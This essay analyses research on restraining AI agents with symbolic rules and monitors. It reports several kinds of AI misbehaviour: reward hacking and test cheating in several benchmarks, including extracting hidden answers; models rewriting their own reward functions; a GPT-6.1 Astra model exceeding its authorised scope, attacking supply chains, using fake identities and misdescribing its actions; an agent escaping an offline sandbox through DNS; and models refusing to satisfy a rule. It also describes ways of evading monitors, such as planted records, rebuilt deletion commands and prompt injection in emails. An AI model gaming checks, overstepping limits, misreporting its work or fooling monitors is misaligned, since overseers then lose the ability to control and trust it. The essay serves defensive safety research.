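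Greater capability need not do harm. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although they cared about the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and gained points by passing checkpoints, so the score rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without flying.

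### Cheating in recent language models

The newer evidence comes mostly from language models that write code or use software tools. Neither these agents nor those in the 2022 study had a restraining bolt, so the results can show whether capable models exploit incomplete scores, but not how often a model would exploit the gaps in a set of temporal formulas.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on the harder set, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated in 54 per cent of its attempts on one version. But newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

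In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for causes of specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. For example, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, and a customer-service assistant could improve its ratings by withholding the rating link from angry customers. They then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, with a relative increase of 32 to 170 per cent.

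On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. This fits the idea that models learn to cheat in training, which relied heavily on mathematics and code. Some of the increase may instead have occurred because earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to cheat.

Extra reasoning had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six cheated more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The ability to reason is evidently different from the willingness to exploit a score, even if training often raises both.

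*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relation with capability. Coding agents were given 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared.

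Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary failure. A weak model may build each part of a database correctly but fail to make the parts work together, without exploiting anything. By contrast, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only memorised the test inputs. The result therefore shows that stronger models do more of what the specification requires, but not whether they are less inclined to cheat.

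Task length had a clearer effect. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably remove the gap, and in some settings the worst cases got worse. An agent that works for longer on a larger task has more opportunities to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted.

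The difficulty of recognising such behaviour can dominate a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The model's cheating included extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents.

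| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's ability, and notes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, so the range comes from how the cheating is labelled. This matters to an authority with a bolt, because a restraint whose sensors could not detect the cheating would have scored it as the last row does.

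Low cheating rates also need careful interpretation. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. METR might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism. It tested models on 21 text games with built-in opportunities to cheat, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined a high rate of honest wins with a low rate of cheating. But a model's behaviour with one kind of exploit did not predict its behaviour with another. An authority therefore couldn't test a model on a few known gaps and assume that it wouldn't exploit others.

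*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, urges caution about applying the results of such experiments outside the laboratory. In one study it discusses, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions in less than 1 per cent of cases. The training was artificial and may have no natural counterpart, but further training against the behaviour didn't eliminate it.

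These studies support the claim that capable models exploit incomplete scores, in some cases often, but they do not show that more capable models always do so more. Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question for bolts, in which an authority writes formulas with known gaps and trains increasingly strong learners under them.

### When ability also improves the honest options

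A more capable robot finds better acceptable behaviour as well as better ways to exploit gaps in the vocabulary. In the first example, it might learn to carry two cokes at a time and earn 12 points from serving minors, so it would no longer gain by choosing a beer on the table worth 9. The same happened in Riverraid, where flying well was the best way to survive.

In a simple model, a robot tries some number of behaviours, all of which keep the bolt's rules, and adopts the one with the highest task reward. One behaviour in ten is a gap. Each behaviour earns a random number of points, with every value in its range equally likely. The table gives the chance that the robot adopts a gap.

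| Behaviours tried | All earn 0–10 | Gaps earn 0–12, others 0–10 | Gaps earn 0–10, others 0–12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 83% | almost 0% |

If gaps and acceptable behaviour yield equal reward, more search doesn't change the robot's chance of ending in a gap. If the best gaps yield slightly more, a thorough search almost always ends in one, even though gaps are rare. If the best acceptable behaviour yields more, greater capability makes the robot safer. The authority therefore learns little about the danger by counting the gaps in a vocabulary unless it also knows how much reward the best ones yield.

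In many tasks, behaviour that exploits a gap in the vocabulary has an advantage. Acceptable behaviour has to respect everything the host cares about, while behaviour that exploits a gap ignores at least one of those things. If respecting that thing takes extra time or effort, as with merging traffic, the best exploit is likely to earn more reward. Greater ability can do more good than harm when respecting it takes no extra time or effort, or when skill keeps the extra small.

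### Stopping before the optimum

The recommendation system helped its users until it optimised too far, which suggests limiting how hard an agent optimises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of a proxy intensifies. A designer would then only need to find the turning point.

The theorem's stated conditions seem too weak to rule out a second turning point, because they assume nothing about the true reward except that it is bounded. Suppose a model makes n attempts and submits the one with the highest proxy score, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let the true reward be 1 for scores from 0.5 to 0.8 and above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. This meets the stated conditions, but the average true reward is 0.31 with one attempt, 0.42 with three, 0.18 with fifteen and 0.63 with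 a hundred, so it turns twice. In the more familiar case, true quality rises with the score up to some level and then falls, and there is only one turning point. Even then, the host has to measure true quality to know when to stop, which is what the vocabulary was supposed to do.

Another approach limits how the agent chooses its actions. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of some ordinary range of behaviour. If human waiters would leave a beer beside a child on one evening in 10,000, a robot that picks from the best 1 per cent of their evenings will do so on at most one evening in 100. This bound holds even for harms the vocabulary leaves out, but it gets weaker as q shrinks, and the robot can do little that no waiter would have done.

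*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a range of possible rewards correlated with the proxy, rather than the proxy alone. It shows that this is equivalent to ordinary optimisation with an added regularising term. Pan and colleagues found exploitation even where the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated, so a high correlation alone does not prevent it.

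Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective as the world changes. At each point, the person has the robot pursue the attributes that would add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, but all four attributes are equally valuable once they reach 5, so the person stops the system there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each stage improves the outcome if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. Without the assumption about waste, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off immediately. The person must also remain able to change the objective.

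A mask fits this scheme better than a normative bolt because changes to a mask take effect at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding every unmentioned attribute constant would also prevent the loss. However, somebody would have to make a robot avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

Limited optimisation also conflicts with the case for reward bolts, because the theorems about them concern optimal policies. If the host stops training early to keep the robot from exploiting unknown gaps, the robot may also break the rules the host did write. A mask would still block the actions it forbids.

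### An agent with no reason to use the gap

The beer on the table was worth 9 points because the designer rewarded beer deliveries no matter who received them. If the designer had given no reward for a drink that reaches a child, leaving the beer would have earned 0 from the task, and the robot would have served coke. The gap in the vocabulary would still exist, but the robot would have no reason to use it.

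This reply requires more than an absence of malice. The robot in the example isn't malicious, and it leaves the beer because its reward gives no weight to the child's safety. An agent will reliably leave such gaps alone only if its rewards or learned preferences already favour what the host wants in cases the host forgot to mention. Some recent models seem to cheat less than their predecessors despite being more capable, so training can influence this tendency. But a bolt does not instil such preferences in the cases its formulas omit, so the host would have to get them from the agent's designer.

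## Can symbolic rules restrain today's language-model agents?

A shop that uses a language model to answer its customers usually pays a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model rather than training one. The shop describes the job in a written prompt and connects the model to tools, which are programs that look up orders, send emails or issue refunds. The model only produces text. When part of that text is formatted as a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The whole system is called a language-model agent. Like the host of the party, the shop has to restrain an agent that somebody else designed.

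Many of the assumptions behind a bolt do not hold for language-model agents. The party robot had a fixed set of state features and a short list of actions. A language-model agent's state is all the text in front of it, and a single action can be any program it writes. Its goal is a paragraph of English. The shop cannot add a bolt's reward during training, because the developer controls that process, and the finished model has no inputs reserved for the states of an automaton.

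The formulas, the automata and the log can still be used with language-model agents. Each tool call has a name, arguments and a result, so a program outside the model can turn a run into a trace and check it. That program can also hold back a call before it runs, as a preemptive bolt does. Losing the automaton states is less of a problem for these agents than for the party robot, which couldn't remember whom it had served. An agent's text normally includes its earlier calls, from which the model can often work out what an automaton would have recorded.

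### Rules for single calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposed a small language for such checks. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the model to reconsider. Each condition is a Python function that returns true or false, and so plays the same role as a bolt's labelling function.

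Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 per cent. The researchers report a rate above 90 per cent, apparently because they leave out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. They inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

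In a household simulation, AgentSpec's rules cut the share of hazardous tasks that the agent completed from as much as 79 per cent in a category to zero. Its success on safe tasks also fell, from 59 to 54 per cent. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds, while a coding task took 25 seconds on average. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained, so the results don't show how AgentSpec would handle a risk that nobody had described.

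### One call, many effects

In the coding test, the agent does nearly everything through one action, "run this Python program". A rule based only on that action's name would have to allow all programs or forbid all of them, so AgentSpec's conditions test the program's text. One rule prompts the user to inspect any program that requests a web page from outside an approved list and outputs what it finds. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting deletions by looking for a command such as "rm", which removes files.

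A program can delete a file without containing that command. It can call Python's own functions for removing files, overwrite the file with nothing, assemble the command from two harmless-looking pieces of text, or download and run a second program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would make their checks more accurate. But no method of analysis can be perfect. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. An authority can still allow only programs that its analyser can show to be harmless, but it will then reject some useful ones.

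The host can also monitor the program's effects instead of its text. The operating system handles every file deletion and network connection, whatever code requested it, so a rule at this level covers every way of deleting a file. But these events are much finer-grained than the ones the authority cares about. The operating system can record that a program wrote 4,000 bytes to a certain file, but that record doesn't show whether the write changed the terms of a customer's contract. The host faced the same problem with a robot that chooses its joint torques.

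Technical limits do not depend on an agent's understanding of an instruction, but they can also have gaps. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot in September 2026 through a weakness involving DNS, which translates website names into addresses. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

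### Rules about the order of calls

Many policies require one thing to happen before another. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C to enforce such policies. One of its rules for a shop lets the agent look up an order only after it has successfully identified a customer and the shop's database shows that the order belongs to that customer. The label for the second requirement comes from the database, not from the conversation, so it is as reliable as the shop's records and a persuasive customer cannot change it.

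As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C identifies the call and fetches any facts it needs from the database. A solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, then checks whether the run could still satisfy the rules if the call went ahead. If it couldn't, Agent-C has the model generate the call again. After a set number of failures, Agent-C substitutes an error message that has no effect on the tools. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has satisfied the rules so far, it still satisfies them after any call Agent-C allows.

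The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates conversations between an agent and the customers of a shop or an airline. They added 17 hostile tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, to the shop's 115 ordinary ones. The table gives the results for the shop.

| Model | Restraint | Ordinary tasks within policy | Ordinary tasks completed within policy | Hostile tasks within policy |
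| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% |

The unrestrained models had the shop's policy in their prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it best with ordinary customers but kept to it in only four of the 17 hostile tasks. In one hostile task, it tried to send a refund to a different account because the customer insisted. Prose rules that work well in normal use can evidently fail when a user presses the model to break them.

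The theorem already predicts the perfect compliance scores, which makes them less impressive. Kamath and colleagues also report that Agent-C reduced harm to zero, but this follows from perfect compliance, because they define harm as a forbidden outcome reached by breaking the policy. The completion rates are more informative. Forcing the agent to follow the rules did not make it less useful, and in the shop it completed more tasks than before. With the airline's customers, Qwen3-32B did slightly better under AgentSpec. Agent-C also made the agent slower. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds to do an ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it.

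The set-up leaves room for evasion. Some policies require the customer's consent, so the researchers gave the agent a tool to record that the customer has confirmed an action. Because the agent calls the tools, it presumably reports the consent itself. If it called this tool without asking the customer, the trace would still satisfy the rule.

*MENTOR* (2026) has rules that can include duties as well as prohibitions. The agent must fulfill these duties before it declares the task done, so each has a deadline, unlike the party robot's duty to serve every guest. When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns advice to the model, such as the name of a call that has to come first. This advice roughly substitutes for the automaton states that the robot received, and it needs no training. But the customer's request and some tool results are in ordinary language, so MENTOR relies on another language model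 to turn them into labels.

### Exact monitors and unreliable labels

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much depends on the labels. They used thousands of recorded runs instead of running their own agents, and checked them with a monitor for a temporal logic that can also refer to particular people, objects and lengths of time. Each of their five general rules forbids an agent from taking a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting data or paying money, unless an approval came earlier in the run.

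The runs came from three collections. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the emails and other material that an agent reads. STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one. R-Judge covers a wider range of risks, including bad advice and breaches of privacy.

| Recorded runs | Rule | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
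| AgentDojo, banking | no payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | no payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| STAC | five general rules | 71.8% | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | five general rules | 23.6% | 16.3% |

For AgentDojo, the "harmful runs" are attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o. None of its runs contains an approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start. "No payment without approval" therefore has the same effect as "no payment", and a list of forbidden words would have worked as well as temporal logic. Alarms in 29 per cent of harmless runs are too many for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs for a person to review. Another limit is that most of the harm in R-Judge lies in what the agent writes, which a rule about the order of calls does not cover.

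The rule about unknown payees uses the history to allow a payment only to somebody who has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, but across all the recorded models the new rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs and added none.

The monitor was also easy to fool. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker as a payee. The monitor accepted the payment in 94 per cent of these runs. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted lines then had no effect, and the rule caught as many real attacks as before. The original and repaired rules gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so an authority that tested only on such runs could not have told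 them apart. The repair does not protect against an attacker who controls the lookup tool.

Kekatos and colleagues also checked the STAC result with four monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All four flagged the same 347 of 483 chains. This is good evidence that the monitors apply the formula correctly, but it does not test the labels, which were the same for all four. The labels came from matching keywords in tool names. In an early version, "ack", meant to detect an acknowledgement, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. When a person classified 54 tool names, the keyword labels matched on 47.

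### From a policy document to formulas

People wrote the formulas for all of these tests. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) leave most of that work to a language model, because real policies often fill long documents. GPT-4o extracts the individual policies and translates each into a temporal formula. It then splits rules that are too vague to check and merges duplicates, and human experts can correct the results. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that kind of action. It assigns values to their fluents by searching the agent's history and asking smaller models yes-or-no questions, and a program checks the formulas.

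ShieldAgent may allow an action that violates a rule. Some of the extracted rules are wrong or matter little, so ShieldAgent learns a weight for each rule from examples of safe and unsafe actions. It then compares acting with not acting, and gives each option a probability proportional to e^W, where W is the total weight of the rules that the option satisfies. It allows the action if the probability of acting exceeds that of not acting by at least a set margin.

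Suppose one rule forbids sending customers' data outside the company and another requires a reply to every request, with invented weights of 1 and 2. A reply that contains the data satisfies only the second rule, and silence satisfies only the first. Sending the reply then has a probability of e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and silence has 0.27. With a margin of zero, ShieldAgent would allow the reply. Someone who read only the formulas, without the weights, could not tell that the second rule can override the first.

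Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on more than 3,000 unsafe runs by web agents, along with safe ones. It gave the right verdict in about 91 per cent of cases and flagged 4.8 per cent of the safe runs. Each case took around ten queries to GPT-4o and half a minute. When GPT-4o was simply shown the whole policy and asked for a verdict, it took about six seconds but was right only three-quarters of the time.

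ShieldAgent usually recognised violations, but it was much less successful at preventing them in live tests, where it checked each step and gave feedback the agent could use to correct itself. On GitLab, a site where programmers share code, the proportion of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23 to 51 per cent, so nearly half still broke a policy. On a maps site, it rose from 68 to 81 per cent.

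Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules and examined the errors. When given examples of important system files, o1 wrote rules that protected those files but missed similar ones. When asked to prevent harm from pouring liquids, it banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant. Wang and colleagues describe 95.56 per cent both as the share of household risks that the rules stopped and as the rules' precision. They report recall of 70.96 per cent, which would mean the rules missed nearly three in ten unsafe cases, if "recall" has its usual meaning. A human reviewer might catch such mistakes, but Siu and colleagues found that people often approve specifications that allow behaviour they should rule out.

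### Training a language model on temporal rules

Whoever trains a model can also restore the half of the bolt that the shop has to do without. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, did this on a small scale. They write a procedure as a list of temporal formulas with weights and score each run by

C = 1 − (weight of the broken formulas ÷ weight of all formulas)

They then used this score to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on 300 short exercises with simple arithmetic tools. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the right answer, and a quarter for resemblance to a correct run. On a separate benchmark of 360 tasks, average compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78, correct answers rose from 13 to 57 per cent, and the average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. On types of procedure absent from training, compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80.

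This comes close to a restraining bolt for a language model, and it suggests that temporal formulas can serve as a training signal there too. However, it doesn't test the difficult part of a bolt's job, which is to restrain an agent that earns more reward by breaking a rule, like the robot under the host's rule about alcohol. The formulas in these exercises describe how to do the task, so following them helps the model find the right answer. The reward also favoured runs that resembled the correct one, so the improvement can't be attributed to the formulas alone.

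Elkoussy and Perez also used their formulas to check the calls of seven larger models during their runs. In one setting, the software blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. Compliance rose for five models and fell for two. In a stricter setting, the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models complied less than they had with no enforcement. A run that stops early may never reach the steps that other rules require. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a real workflow halfway can itself do damage, for instance by leaving a transaction incomplete.

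A model can also satisfy a rule by doing nothing useful, like the merchant that stayed near home. One rule required every name in an answer to have appeared in a tool's output, so a refusal, which contains no names, could not break it. When a stricter prompt told models to answer only from the evidence or refuse, more runs followed the rule, mostly because the models refused.

### Would a model of the world close the gap?

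All these systems rely on whoever writes the rules to know what a call will lead to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and others, proposes putting that knowledge into the system. A "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Agent-C has a specification and a verifier, but instead of a world model it has only the record of past calls and the current contents of a database.

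Such a system could in principle handle the beer on the table. Given a rule that no child may drink alcohol and a model in which children pick up glasses within reach, the verifier would reject leaving the beer there, even though the host never wrote a fluent for it. It could likewise judge a computer program by its predicted effects rather than by the name of the call. It would not protect the guest with the nut allergy, because a specification that doesn't mention allergies would allow the biscuits.

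The world model only has to cover all the effects that matter to the specification, but where possible it should be cautious and allow for more than could really happen. For the water tank, that takes little more than the largest possible flow in each direction. For a party, it takes a model of people. In a fully cautious model, any guest might do anything with a glass. An adult might hand a beer to a child, so the only policy with a guarantee is to serve no alcohol. A more useful robot requires an assumption about what adults will do, which no proof can establish. Language-model agents make the problem harder because much of what they do is write to people, and the effect of a message depends on who reads it and what they already believe.

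Uncertainty about the model also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The real chance of a violation could then be as high as about 1 per cent, and a tighter proof would hardly change that. Optimisation can increase the risk, because an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan among those that pass verification will tend to find plans that pass only because the model leaves out some of their effects.

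Such guarantees therefore suit closed systems best. For example, a programmer can list the effects of a refund, at least those within the shop's database.

### What the GPT-6.1 Astra finding implies

People often don't write down all the limits they expect an agent to follow. A programmer who asks an agent to repair one piece of software does not usually add that it should stay out of other people's computers. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to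 Mint, the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and ensuring that it avoided unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Neither report specifies how often the model overstepped.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations of cybersecurity work, which Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* summarises. The model carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it carried on even though its instructions put anything not listed out of scope. Sometimes it noted in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's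 usual safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it realised it was in a simulation.

These results are evidence against relying on prose instructions alone. The instructions in the simulations were explicit, and the model at least sometimes understood them, so clearer wording would probably not have been enough. The results also give us less reason to hope that a capable agent will avoid exploiting gaps in its rules simply because it knows what people want.

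They say little about symbolic rules, because none of the reports mentions a symbolic monitor in these tests. One could easily write the scope as a formula:

□(contact → listed)

Here "contact" means that the agent is connecting to a computer, and "listed" means that the computer is on the approved list. Software that enforced the formula would block a connection to an unlisted computer regardless of the model's reasoning. The agent could not justify the connection as "not explicitly forbidden", since the rule forbids connections to all computers not on the list.

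It is less clear that this formula would have stopped the behaviour in the simulations. According to Eastern Eye, the model also invented identities, posted comments from fake accounts and tried to slip malicious code into open-source software. A programming agent may have good reason to use sites where people share and discuss code, so those sites could well be on the list. The monitor would then need a label for "malicious code" or "false identity", and it would again depend on a classifier to apply that label.

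The inaccurate reports matter for any rule that relies on what the agent says, as Agent-C's rule about the customer's consent seems to. If the customer consented by pressing a button on the shop's website, the consent would reach the monitor without passing through the agent.
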